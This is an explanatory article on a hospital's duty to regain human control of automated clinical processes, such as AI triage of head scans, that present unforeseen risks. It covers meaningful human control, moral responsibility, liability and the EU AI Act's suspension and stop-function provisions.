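# The hospital's duty to regain human control of automated clinical processes that present unforeseen risks

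## What does it mean for a hospital to regain control of an automated process?

Hospitals leave many steps in patient care to software, such as putting scans in order of urgency, releasing laboratory results and sounding bedside alarms. Any such step is an automated clinical process, whether the software follows fixed rules or uses artificial intelligence (AI). A hospital approves the process based on the risks known at the time. Sometimes that knowledge proves wrong or incomplete, and the process endangers patients in a way that nobody foresaw. The duty to regain human control is the hospital's duty, as an institution, to put people back in charge when that happens.

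In a hypothetical hospital, the emergency scanner takes a hundred head scans a day, and about five of them show bleeding in the brain. Software analyses every scan and moves those with a suspected bleed to the top of the radiologists' list without anyone's approval. Radiologists still read every scan, so the software doesn't diagnose anyone, but it determines who waits. When it was approved, the software missed one bleed in twenty, or about one patient every four days. Then the scanner's manufacturer installs an update that slightly changes how the machine builds its images, and the software starts to miss eight bleeds in twenty. About two patients a day with a bleed now wait in the ordinary queue, perhaps two hours, for a reading they would otherwise have had in ten minutes.

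The automated process here is the ordering of the list, which depends as much on the scanner and the radiologists' working habits as on the program. The unforeseen risk is the delay. A risk is unforeseen if nobody identified it when the hospital approved the process, or if people judged it far less likely or less serious than it proves to be. The hospital regains control when people can again make decisions about the process, which requires information, time, authority and a working alternative. The head of radiology would have to know that misses have risen, and since when. Someone needs time to investigate and the authority to stop the software from ordering the list. The hospital also needs another way to order the scans, such as by the urgency that the referring doctor wrote on the request. If it switched the software off without a replacement, all five bleeds a day would wait in the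 general queue instead of two.

### Tools that advise and tools that act

An advisory tool gives output that a person must act on. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, an article on European data protection law, describes a typical example in which an application classifies a photograph of a skin lesion as benign or malignant, and the doctor looks at both the photograph and the classification before making a diagnosis. An acting tool changes care without a person approving each step. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* sets the threshold between the two where the dentist authorises an objective and the machine carries it out, as when a robot guides an implant along an approved path while the dentist watches and can interrupt.

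The head-scan software never touches a patient, but it is an acting tool because it reorders the list before anyone has looked. A wrong position on the list therefore takes effect without a doctor's approval, whereas a wrong suggestion about a skin lesion harms the patient only if a doctor accepts it.

The distinction between software that informs a decision and software that drives it is less firm in practice than on paper. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that European device rules base this distinction on the tool's intended purpose, while its actual influence depends on how people respond to it. If doctors accept nearly every suggestion (the tendency known as automation bias), an advisory tool works much like an acting one. A hospital that classifies a tool as advisory still has to find out how much staff on the ward rely on it, because the classification records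 only what the maker intended.

Finer scales exist. Bitterman, Aerts and Mak proposed one in 2020, adapting the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. It has five steps:

1. data presentation
2. clinical decision support
3. conditional automation, with a clinician as backup
4. high automation
5. full automation, in any medical setting

The head-scan software is hard to place on the scale. It seems to belong at the second level because it makes no diagnosis and leaves every reading to a radiologist, but it also reorders the list without supervision, which suggests a higher level.

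*When Doctors and AI Interact* (Verdicchio and Perin, 2022) objects to the scale on other grounds. The scale sets "the clinician" against "the AI" and puts liability on either the clinician or the AI's developer, when many more people contribute to any result. The paper's example is a program that looks for malformations in the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres joining the two halves of the brain. A diagnosis made with it depends on the company that supplied the scanner, another that supplied the image-cleaning software, the technicians and hospitals that contributed to a reference atlas of the brain, the researchers who chose which measurements to take, the programmers, and the clinician who uses the result. A fault or a poor choice by any of them can produce the same missed diagnosis. If the program is a neural network, which learns from examples, the list also includes whoever set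 up the network and whoever supplied the examples.

The objection is a good one here because the trouble in the head-scan case began with the scanner's manufacturer, which has no place on a scale running from clinician to AI. A hospital can use the level to judge roughly how much attention staff should pay, but not to find out whom to contact. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, likewise regard a single ordered scale of autonomy as insufficient because it lacks context and ignores differences in function. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, on robots in clinical care, proposes reporting four things separately: what the robot can do, what the AI can recommend, how far the work proceeds without human input, and who sets goals, approves, overrides and remains accountable. A hospital trying to regain control of a process most needs the last of these, which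 a single number omits.

### Meaningful human control

The control that people should keep over an automated process is usually called meaningful human control, a term that comes from arguments about weapons. The British government had told parliament that weapon systems would always be under human control. *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by the British campaign group Article 36, replied that this could mean almost nothing, since even a fully autonomous weapon has a human who sets some parameters of its mission. The group asked that every individual attack involve adequate information about the target and the likely effects, a positive action by a human operator to start the attack, and accountability for the outcome.

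*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives a philosophical account of meaningful human control and argues that the concept applies to health care too. It builds on Fischer and Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people control an action when the mechanism that leads to it is their own and responds to reasons. The paper extends this idea from individuals to people and machines working together, and arrives at two necessary conditions for such control, tracking and tracing.

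Tracking requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts on which those reasons bear. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare it to a thermometer, whose mercury moves with the temperature and stays put when only the humidity changes. The definition concerns what would happen as well as what does happen. For the head-scan software it comes to two conditionals:

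- If a scan showed a bleed, the software would move it up.
- If a scan showed no bleed, the software would leave it where it was.

Both have to hold over a wide enough range of circumstances. Software that is right only with some probability can still qualify, as long as people set a reasonable reliability threshold for the purpose. After the update, the conditional about bleeds fails.

Control may have failed long before the update. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that sorted new photographs of wolves and huskies without error by detecting snow in the background. If the head-scan software had always relied on some texture that the old scanner gave to blood, then it was never tracking bleeds, and the update exposed this. So a clean record over a year does not show that the hospital had control during that year. It is difficult to decide how wide the range of circumstances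 must be, and the definition leaves this to context. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues suggest writing the limits down. They borrow the term "operational design domain" from carmakers, who use it for the conditions under which a driving system is designed to work, and add moral limits to the technical ones. A domain for the head-scan software could name the version of the scanner's own software. The update would then have put the tool outside its domain on the day it was installed, before any patient had waited.

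Another question is whose reasons count, and what to do when they conflict. Every scan that moves up the list pushes others down. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that the theory of meaningful human control has paid too little attention to cases where the reasons, once weighed, favour no single course. This problem hardly arises with the fault itself, since nobody thinks that missed bleeds should wait, but it could well arise when the hospital has to choose another order for the list.

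Tracing requires that at least one person who designs, runs or uses the system can understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and that the same person understands that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon whose programmers know its limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, who accept it but overestimate the weapon. Everyone in this example means well, but no one meets both requirements.

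The head-scan case can go wrong in the same way. Engineers at the provider, the company that develops and sells the software, know that it is sensitive to changes in the images, but they consider its use the hospital's concern. The head of radiology accepts responsibility for the list but believes that the software works with any scanner. The technician who allowed the update does not know that another program depends on the images. Putting the head of radiology's name on a form would not fix this. Kozlovski reads tracing as requiring a responsible person who has the training for the role and a system built so that they can act on it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues hold that responsibility should match a person's ability and authority to control the system.

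It is doubtful that medicine has absorbed much of this. Hille, Hummel and Braun (2023), in *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, reviewed 42 health-related publications that use the phrase "meaningful human control" and found no robust concept among them. Only eight mentioned tracking and tracing. Publications that specified who exercises control mostly named clinicians, and those that specified who makes control possible mostly named designers. Hille and colleagues think this is too narrow and want institutions included. They also warn against using the phrase as a label of approval, because a system can be under meaningful human control and still be irresponsible to use.

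### Kinds of unforeseen risk

In the head-scan case as described so far, the risk came from a later change around the tool. This is called dataset shift, where a change in patients, equipment or practice makes a model's inputs differ from those it was built on. Verdicchio and Perin note that a model can also become incomplete when a type of disease emerges that its makers did not know about. A hospital that examined the tool properly before such a change may therefore end up running a process it has not examined.

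Other risks are identified from the start but misjudged. Suppose the approval committee accepted the original miss rate because it assumed that unflagged scans wait half an hour at most, but at night, with one radiologist on duty, they wait four hours. One party may also foresee a risk better than another, as with the programmers and commanders above. The provider may know of a weakness that the hospital has badly underestimated.

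There are also risks that nobody has imagined. For example, when two scans arrive at the same instant, the software might overwrite an entry as it moves a scan, so that a patient disappears from the list. The committee had considered that bleeds might be put in the wrong place in the queue, but not that patients might be missing from it, so nobody checks for missing patients.

These kinds can be hard to tell apart in a live case. If the software had been relying on a quirk of the old scanner, the update triggered the failure, but the weakness was there from the beginning and nobody had thought of it. The difference matters in practice because reversing the update would bring the flags back but leave in place a tool liable to fail at the next change.

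A risk can also be actual or potential. It is actual if the process as it now runs exposes patients to it, even if no one has been harmed yet, and potential if something else has to happen first. The emergency scanner poses an actual risk from the first hour after the update, even if no patient with a bleed arrives until the evening. If the hospital has a second scanner due for the same update next month, that scanner poses a potential risk.

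Verdicchio and Perin would count both. They sketch a preventive system of law in which people may suspend, reprogram or even destroy an AI system if it has caused, is about to cause, or could cause damage that warrants intervention. Every tool in a hospital could cause such damage, so they also require a judgment of "objective risk". When damage is only possible, the case for intervening depends mostly on this judgment, but they do not say how high the risk must be. The judgment is fairly easy for the second scanner, because the same update has already failed next door.

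### Why overriding one output is not enough

In the weapons debate, it was unclear what people were supposed to control. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) observed that Article 36 had called for control over individual attacks, but that others called for control without specifying this. They might have meant control over the attack, the weapon's critical functions or the whole weapon system. Hospitals face a similar ambiguity, because a radiologist who rejects a wrong output controls that output while the process keeps running.

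In the head-scan case, a radiologist overrides the software by reaching an unflagged scan, seeing blood and telephoning the emergency department. This is good care, but it comes two hours late. The radiologist could hardly have acted sooner, because a missed bleed looks like any other unflagged scan on the list and there is nothing to reject. The correction also does not help the next patient, whose place on the list the software has already set. If eight radiologists share the work, each now sees a late bleed about every four days instead of about once a month, and might put the increase down to bad luck.

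Checking each move before it takes effect would not help much either. Article 36 held that human control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out many attacks that each need timely consideration. The software presents a similar problem because it sorts a hundred scans a day. To verify every position on the list, someone would have to read each scan as it arrived, which would make the software unnecessary.

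An individual clinician can still warn the hospital of a problem. Verdicchio and Perin hold that doctors may normally trust a tool whose makers have certified its quality, but that once its output differs markedly from what they are used to, they have a duty to check how it is working, with its designers' help if necessary. The radiologist can report the late bleeds, but normally lacks the authority to take the software off the list, reverse the scanner's update, or send emergency head scans to the machine that has not yet been updated. Someone must hold those powers on the hospital's behalf and hear about the late bleeds in time to use them.

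## Why would a hospital owe this duty, if nobody could have foreseen the risk?

People do not usually blame someone for harm that he or she could not have expected, so a duty about unforeseen risks needs explaining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes the usual philosophical view that a person is blameworthy only if he or she had enough control over the action and was sufficiently aware of what he or she was doing. In the entry's example, John presses a button that starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. Blame for the consequences of an action usually requires that they were reasonably foreseeable.

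The committee that approved the head-scan software is in a similar position to John. It accepted a tool that missed one bleed in twenty, and it had no reason to expect that a scanner update would raise this to eight. If people can be blamed only for what they could have foreseen, and nobody could have foreseen this failure, the hospital seems to have done nothing wrong, and it is hard to see why it would owe a duty.

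A hospital can owe this duty without being to blame for the risk, because the duty concerns what it does next. Alvarez and Littlejohn observe in *When Ignorance is No Excuse* that philosophers largely agree that innocent ignorance of the facts excuses people, but debate whether it also removes their obligations. The hospital's duty does not depend on settling that debate, because the hospital is no longer ignorant once it discovers the fault.

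### From excuse to duty

Suppose the update is installed on day 0, someone counts the late bleeds on day 20, and the hospital takes the software off the list on day 30. After the update, the software misses about 1.75 more bleeds a day. In the first twenty days, about 35 extra patients wait too long, and ignorance may excuse the hospital for those delays. In the next ten days, another 17 or 18 wait too long. The fault is the same, but the hospital can foresee these later delays because it now knows the software is leaving many more bleeds unflagged.

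According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers think that a person must foresee exactly the kind of event that occurs, such as Mary's broken arm, while others think it enough to foresee that someone might get hurt. On day 20 the hospital meets both standards, since it expects bleeds to be read late. It may not know why this is happening, but neither standard requires it to know the cause. A hospital that waits for a full technical explanation before acting therefore can't use ignorance as an excuse for delays to patients in the meantime.

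Foreseeing harm does not by itself oblige anyone to prevent it. A visitor who overhears two radiologists discussing the late bleeds can foresee more of them. The hospital differs because it put the process to work and can stop it. The House of Lords relied on a similar connection in an English criminal case, *Regina Respondent and Miller Appellant* (1983). Miller was squatting in an empty house, fell asleep while smoking, and woke to find the mattress smouldering. He moved to the next room and went back to sleep, and the fire spread. English criminal law does not generally require a stranger to put out a fire, but the court upheld Miller's conviction for arson because he had created the danger, though by accident, and did nothing about it once he knew.

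The analogy is imperfect because Miller lit the cigarette himself, whereas the scanner's manufacturer wrote the update. But the hospital chose the software, connected it to the scanner and allowed the update. It also has a responsibility for its patients that Miller did not have for the owner of the house. The same reasoning applies to the second scanner, where the hospital can now foresee harm that no patient has yet suffered.

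### When the hospital should have looked

The case is harder if the hospital could have found out sooner. Suppose a weekly count of late bleeds would have revealed the problem on day 7, but managers had dropped the count to save staff time. The hospital is still innocently ignorant when about 12 of the first 35 delayed patients are affected, but it could easily have known about the problem by the time the other 23 are.

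Most philosophers hold that ignorance does not fully excuse people who are to blame for being ignorant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Holly Smith calls the earlier lapse a "benighting act", which is something a person does or fails to do that leaves them without knowledge they later need. John might have thrown away the gym's instruction booklet or failed to read a warning above the button. Dropping the weekly count looks like a benighting act too.

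Some philosophers, such as Michael Zimmerman, think this only raises the same problem about an earlier decision. If blame requires awareness, the managers are to blame for dropping the count only if they realised at the time that it was wrong and might leave the hospital unaware of a problem. If they did not realise this, they are to blame for their ignorance only if it resulted from a still earlier lapse for which they were to blame, and the same question arises about that lapse. Blame therefore always depends on somebody having knowingly done wrong, which may be rare. Other philosophers reply that people can be aware of something without thinking about it at the time. A babysitter who forgets that a child has an allergy and feeds her the wrong food still seems blameworthy. The hospital could be in the same position if the provider's instructions, filed at approval, named the scanner version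 on which the software had been tested.

This dispute matters less to the duty to regain control than it might seem. An omission can be wrong even if nobody is to blame for it, so the hospital may have had a duty to count late bleeds whether or not its managers were to blame for failing to do so. Its duty on day 20 also doesn't depend on who was at fault between day 7 and day 20.

It is less clear how hard a hospital must look for unknown risks. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020) points out that a duty to question all one's beliefs is poor advice, while a duty to reflect "to some reasonable degree" is too vague to help. A hospital could never finish testing every way its software might fail.

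van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, suggests a way round this. He argues that prediction cannot cope with the unknowns of a new technology, and proposes treating its introduction as a social experiment, subject to the ethical principles that govern research on people. *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems* draws out two practical consequences of the experimental view: somebody must monitor the effects closely, and it must be possible in principle to stop. Neither requires anyone to guess what will go wrong. The hospital could not have predicted the trouble with the update, but it could have predicted that some trouble would come, and it could have measured how long patients with bleeds wait, whatever the cause.

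### The principle of confidence

Nobody in a hospital can check everything that colleagues and machines do, so people have to rely on one another up to a point. Verdicchio and Perin locate that point using the principle of confidence, a rule from legal philosophy. People who take part in a shared activity, such as driving or surgery, may assume that the other participants are meeting their own duties of care, and need not keep checking on them. But once evident and concrete signs show that a participant is failing, anyone relying on that person has a duty to act to prevent the harm that may follow.

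A doctor can therefore normally rely on a certified diagnostic tool, but in some circumstances has a "duty to contradict" it. Verdicchio and Perin give the examples of a doctor who uses the tool outside its certified scope and one who trusts it despite concrete and serious doubts. If the head-scan software's certificate covered only the old scanner version, doctors no longer had grounds to rely on the software from the day of the update, even before any bleed was identified late.

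They do not rely on fault to decide what to do with the tool itself, either. They compare AI systems to offenders whom courts do not hold responsible, for instance because of a major mental illness, but whom the law may still restrain because they are dangerous. Since the purpose is to prevent further harm, suspending, reprogramming or prohibiting a system requires no proof that anybody did wrong. The duties and the liability stay with the humans who built, ran or used it.

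Verdicchio and Perin have doubts about their own principle. It assumes that AI systems are normally reliable, and they consider that assumption premature in some cases. Doctors can also only notice signs of error by examining the output, which takes some of the effort that reliance was meant to save. Verdicchio and Perin are most doubtful about opaque systems, such as neural networks whose route from image to result nobody can follow. They consider it imprudent to rely on these systems and suggest that the doctor reach a diagnosis independently, even if nothing looks wrong. Software that explains its results might allow what they call "alert confidence", but an explanation can also mislead, for example by drawing the doctor's attention to one part of an image when the disease is in another.

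Taken literally, the advice on opaque systems would rule out the head-scan software, since nobody can check the order of the list without reading every scan. That seems too strict, because people can find out whether a tool works without understanding how it works. The radiologists' final readings show which patients had bleeds. Anyone who compares a month of those readings with the software's flags will see which bleeds it missed, but one radiologist on one shift can't make that comparison.

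### Why the duty falls on the hospital

Verdicchio and Perin write mainly about doctors, so applying the principle of confidence to a hospital extends their argument. They give this extension some support, because they also want designers, manufacturers, distributors and users to follow organised procedures for preventing harm. Under the extended principle, a hospital may rely on the provider's certificate and the manufacturer's testing until it receives concrete signs of failure, and must then intervene.

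The main reason for extending the duty is that the technician, the radiologists and the provider may each have good reason to rely on somebody else, with the result that nobody checks whether the software works with the updated scanner. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* (Santangelo, De Angelis and colleagues, 2026), a review of 41 legal, ethical and clinical sources, calls this an accountability gap. The review divides responsibility according to what each party controls. Developers are best placed to manage training data, design and the safety of updates, while clinicians control how to interpret an output and what care to give. The institution controls purchasing, integration with other equipment, staffing, access, local testing and monitoring. In the head-scan case, almost everything that went wrong after the update left the manufacturer falls within the institution's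 responsibilities.

The hospital can also see patterns across patients, because the department's records contain every late bleed, while each radiologist meets only an occasional one. If all eight radiologists have noticed late bleeds but nobody has added them up, the hospital has the information, but it is unclear whether it knows about the pattern. Philosophers have not settled this question, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* lists collective responsibility among the directions for future research. A workable answer might be that the hospital knows once staff have reported the signs to someone whose job is to read them. A hospital that gives nobody this job has arguably committed a benighting act of its own.

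The duty also concerns fairness to clinicians. The University of York's *How AI might be throwing moral responsibility in healthcare off balance* (2020) describes a doctor treating sepsis in intensive care with software that advises giving more fluid. The software may work from less information than the doctor has, and it cannot explain its advice. Using it weakens the doctor's control over the decision and understanding of it, which are the two conditions for blame.

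Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* that the doctor may still be blamed. They use the term "liability sink", by analogy with a heat sink, because the doctor would absorb liability that the people who designed, commissioned and approved the system would otherwise share. In the United Kingdom, patients find it easier to sue over a doctor's mistake than to prove a defect in software, and even when the hospital pays as employer, the claim usually rests on the doctor's fault. They compare the doctor to a driver using Tesla's Autopilot. In many collisions, the system gave up control less than a second before impact, leaving the driver nominally in charge but unable to do anything.

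Clinicians seem to expect to be held liable for harm when they use AI tools. *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) describes simulated consultations in which practising clinicians used mock AI tools to advise actors about insulin or caesarean sections. When asked who would be liable for harm, several clinicians answered "me". A simulation can't show how courts would decide, but Lawton and colleagues consider the clinicians' belief correct under current British law. They want liability to match control, and they warn that clinicians who could be held liable may refuse to use the tools. In the head-scan case, some radiologists might then ignore the order of the list while others followed it, so a patient's wait would depend on who was on shift, and nobody would have made a decision about the process.

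Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, arrive at the institution from the ethics of the medical profession. They start from the "internal morality of medicine", Edmund Pellegrino and David Thomasma's idea that medicine is by nature a moral practice aimed at the good of the sick person, to which clinicians publicly commit themselves. Software cannot make such a commitment, so clinicians must stay able to exercise judgment, and even the best of them cannot do so if the institution around them prevents it. The paper sets out five requirements:

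- Clinical judgment has priority, so clinicians can set aside an output that conflicts with the patient's values, the circumstances or their own assessment.
- Nobody forces clinicians to follow the software. Disagreeing with it should be as easy as accepting it, which is not the case if the screen demands a written reason only for disagreement.
- Clinicians can trace and understand outputs well enough to judge them, which at minimum means knowing how the tool performed in testing, how it tends to fail and on whom its makers trained it.
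- Patients know when AI contributes to their care, and what its limits are.
- Clinicians keep authority over their tools. The institution decides which ones are available, and the clinician decides which of these to use for a given patient.

Hospital managers have to carry out much of this, since a radiologist cannot redesign the screen. But the requirements mainly protect a clinician making a decision about one patient. Omeljančiuk and colleagues say that the safety of the system is a question for "before and around" that encounter, which is where the head-scan fault occurs. A radiology department could meet all five requirements and still leave two patients a day waiting too long. So the paper supports a duty to make control possible for clinicians, but the duty to take back the process itself has to rest on the hospital's knowledge of the danger and its power to act.

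### Does an accurate system deserve deference?

Someone might object that a good system ought to surprise people. If software detects bleeds better than radiologists do, its most surprising outputs may be findings that radiologists would miss. A hospital that intervened at every surprise would lose the benefit of the software.

*Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* (Redrup Hill, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) reports on workshops with 31 developers, pathologists, patient representatives and other experts about software that examines cell samples from the oesophagus for early signs of disease. Participants raised a related worry about "AI exceptionalism", meaning a stricter standard for AI than for people. They pointed out that an overstretched health service also harms patients by failing to automate. Redrup Hill and colleagues conclude that AI should be compared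 with existing practice, which is also imperfect.

Omeljančiuk and colleagues accept part of the objection. They agree that a clinician who declines without justification to use a tool shown to reduce errors is failing professionally. But they hold that the tool's accuracy does not oblige the clinician to defer to it, because a tool that does well across a population may still be wrong for an individual patient.

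A hospital has another reply, which depends on what is surprising. If a tool with an intact record flags a scan that looks normal, the flag is a good reason to look again. But a sudden fall in the tool's record weakens the reason for trusting it, because that trust was based on the record. The hospital trusted the head-scan software because it performed well on images from the old scanner version, and that performance is no longer much of a guide.

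The objection does show that a hospital can regain control without switching the software off. If the urgency marked by referring doctors would bring forward only nine in every twenty bleeds, the hospital might do better to keep the software running and have someone search the rest of the queue. The choice depends on how much harm stopping the software would do.

### When human control is only a formality

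Another objection, supported by good evidence, is that putting a person in charge often changes nothing. Santangelo and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with AI support. When the software suggested a wrong category, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from about 80% to below 20%, and even very experienced readers were right only 45.5% of the time.

Doctors may also overestimate their independence. In a survey of 929 doctors by the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, 54% felt they would be confident ignoring a recommendation they disagreed with, according to the white paper by Lawton and colleagues. But in the simulated consultations, clinicians who disagreed with the tool described second-guessing themselves, discomfort and guilt. Lawton and colleagues also warn of "algorithmic deference", where clinicians follow an output they do not trust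 because this seems easier to defend later.

This evidence is a strong objection to a hospital responding to an unforeseen risk by telling its radiologists to be more careful. It is a much weaker objection to human control when the hospital has equipped people to exercise it. Santangelo and colleagues propose a test to distinguish the two cases, under which a person has meaningful control only if they have enough competence, time, information and authority, and an effective alternative. The table applies this test to a radiologist working alone at night, whom the hospital has told to watch for missed bleeds.

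| Condition | The radiologist's position | What the hospital could provide |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Recognises a bleed, but has never learned how the software fails | Training on the tool's known limits |
| Time | Has a full queue and finds a missed bleed only on reaching it | A second reader for unflagged scans |
| Information | Sees single late cases | A count of late bleeds across all shifts |
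| Authority | Can correct a diagnosis, but cannot take the software off the list | Someone on call who can |
| Effective alternative | Has no other way to order the scans | A list ordered by the referring doctor's urgency |

The radiologist lacks four of the five conditions and part of the other, and being more vigilant would not supply any of them. Meeting one condition well does not make up for lacking another. The Tesla driver, for example, had a steering wheel and the knowledge and authority to use it, but did not have time.

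A literature review proposed the test, but no trial supports it. The test also sets no threshold for how fully each condition must be met, which has to depend on the process. If staff need an hour to take over, the delay might be tolerable for a list of routine scans but could be fatal for a pump that delivers a drug into a vein.

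## Does the law already require it?

The European Union has a rule that expressly requires a hospital to stop using a dangerous AI system, but the rule does not apply yet. The United States and England have no such rule, but hospitals there already have older, more general duties. Most of these are duties of reasonable care, so they do not specify whether the hospital should stop a process, restrict it or check it more closely.

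### The European duty to suspend

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets its heaviest duties for systems that it classes as high-risk. Some fall on the provider and others on the deployer, the body that uses the system under its own authority, which in the head-scan case is the hospital. *Article 26*, on the European Commission's website, lists the deployer's duties. Its fifth paragraph requires the hospital to monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions. If the hospital has "reason to consider" that using the system as instructed may result in the system presenting a risk, it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national regulator that polices products) without undue delay, and it must suspend use of the system.

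The duty does not require that a patient has been harmed, so in the head-scan case it could arise before anyone with a bleed had arrived. It also seems to cover the second scanner, which is due for the same update.

The meaning of "risk" comes from Article 79(1) of the Act, which borrows it from a product-safety law, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*, a page in an online edition of the Act, shows. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), a product presents a risk if it could harm people's health or safety, or certain other public interests, more than is considered reasonable and acceptable for its intended purpose or in normal use. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces another, plainer definition from the Act, the probability of harm combined with its severity. By that definition every tool in a hospital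 always presents some risk, and Article 26(5) would be unworkable. The borrowed definition avoids this because it covers only risk above an acceptable level.

The head-scan software probably meets this test, because it now misses eight times as many bleeds as the approval committee accepted. Other cases would be harder to judge, since the definition does not specify who decides what is acceptable. For example, the provider might accept one miss in ten in its documents, while the hospital had approved the tool assuming it would miss one in twenty.

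The 2019 regulation has a separate category for products that present a serious risk, one that calls for rapid intervention by the authorities. Article 26(5) does not use that category, so a hospital can't keep a system running on the ground that the excess risk is only moderate.

The rule covers only AI systems, which the Act defines as systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs. Software that only applies rules written by people is generally not covered. For example, a laboratory program that releases every potassium result between two fixed limits can also endanger patients, but Article 26(5) would not oblige a hospital to suspend it.

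### What "reason to consider" leaves unclear

Article 26 does not specify how much evidence gives a hospital reason to consider that something is wrong. Suppose the software misses two of the five patients with bleeds on the first day after the update. At the old miss rate, two or more misses in a day would happen by chance about once every six weeks, so a hospital that suspended the software each time would do so about eight times a year even if the software had not got worse. If it misses two of five again on the second day, the chance of at least four misses in ten at the old rate is about one in a thousand. After a third such day, the chance of at least six in fifteen is about one in 19,000. By then the hospital clearly has reason to consider that something is wrong, but it is hard to say whether it already did on the first evening.

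The wording elsewhere suggests a low threshold. Under Article 79(2), the authority must evaluate a system when it has "sufficient reason to consider" that the system presents a risk. The hospital must act when it has only "reason to consider" that use "may result" in one. If the difference is deliberate, the hospital has to act on weaker evidence than the regulator does. This makes some sense, since the hospital is closer to the patients and can reverse a suspension the next day. A low threshold also means a hospital can't wait for the provider to agree that there is a fault.

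It is also unclear whose reasons count when each radiologist has seen only one or two late bleeds. "Have reason" could mean that somebody in authority must have drawn the conclusion. On a stricter reading, the hospital need only hold evidence from which a careful deployer would have drawn it. The duty to monitor, in the same paragraph, favours the stricter reading, because otherwise a hospital could avoid having to suspend a system by neglecting to monitor it.

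Another difficulty is that the duty to suspend concerns use "in accordance with the instructions". If the instructions restrict the head-scan software to the old scanner version, using it after the update breaks them, and the duty to suspend doesn't literally apply. The hospital would still have to stop using the software on the updated scanner, because Article 26(1) separately requires it to follow the instructions. Under Article 26(4), a hospital that controls the input data must also make sure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The scanner's images are input data, and the hospital allowed the change to them. However, the hospital might escape the duty to tell the authority.

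The hardest question is what suspension requires when the alternative is worse. With the faulty software, two patients a day with bleeds wait too long, but ordering the list by the urgency the referring doctors assigned would raise that to an average of 2.75. Article 26(5) has no exception for this situation and does not mention measures short of suspension.

A hospital could argue that it has suspended the dangerous use if it stops relying on the software alone and has a second reader search the unflagged scans as they arrive. The software would then only move some patients up the queue, and nobody would be waiting because of a missed flag. This reading seems sensible, but no court has had to consider it. A regulator could reply that the text requires the hospital to suspend its use of the system, and that the hospital is still using it.

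"Without undue delay" applies grammatically to informing others, and the duty to suspend use has no time limit of its own. The natural reading is that a hospital should suspend the system at least as quickly as it reports the danger, because it would make little sense to let it report promptly and then leave the system on. The paragraph gives no conditions for resuming use.

The European Commission may settle some of this in its guidelines. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, requires them to cover Article 26. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reported in May that guidelines on complying with the high-risk duties were still to come.

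### A stop function, and someone to use it

A hospital can suspend a system only if it has a way to do so. Article 14 makes this a design requirement, so the duty falls mainly on the provider. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply a high-risk system that lets the people overseeing it detect anomalies and unexpected performance. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state.

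The Act therefore treats overriding one output and stopping the system as separate powers, and a radiologist who corrects a late diagnosis uses only the first. The requirement that the system stop in a safe state is also useful, because it would mean that the hospital has to switch to another way of ordering the list at the moment the head-scan software stops.

All these powers are qualified by the words "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider might argue that a tool which only sorts a list does not need a stop button. The provider may also meet the requirement by identifying a measure for the hospital to carry out, instead of building one into the product. The stop function could then amount to a paragraph in the manual telling the hospital to disconnect the software from the list, and the hospital would have to check that its staff could do this at night.

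Article 26(2) requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This comes close to the five conditions for meaningful control that Santangelo and colleagues proposed, but it omits time and an effective alternative, unless "support" includes them. Article 26(3) leaves hospitals free to organise their own staff, so the Act does not determine which post should have the power to stop an automated process.

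### Reporting a serious incident

The Act treats a risk and a serious incident differently. A serious incident is a malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to death, serious harm to health, an infringement of fundamental rights or certain other kinds of damage. The word "indirectly" matters for software that never touches a patient. If a malfunction leaves a scan in the ordinary queue and the patient dies because of the delay, the malfunction has indirectly led to the death.

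A hospital that has identified a serious incident must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Draft guidance that the European Commission published for consultation in 2025 interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The sentence about incidents does not repeat the duty to suspend, but a death linked to the software would normally give the hospital reason to consider that the software presents a risk, so both duties would arise together.

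artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* requires the provider to report the incident to the authorities, ordinarily within 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of it. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may submit an incomplete report first. If the hospital can't reach the provider, Article 73 applies to the hospital with the necessary changes, which seems to mean that the hospital must report the incident itself.

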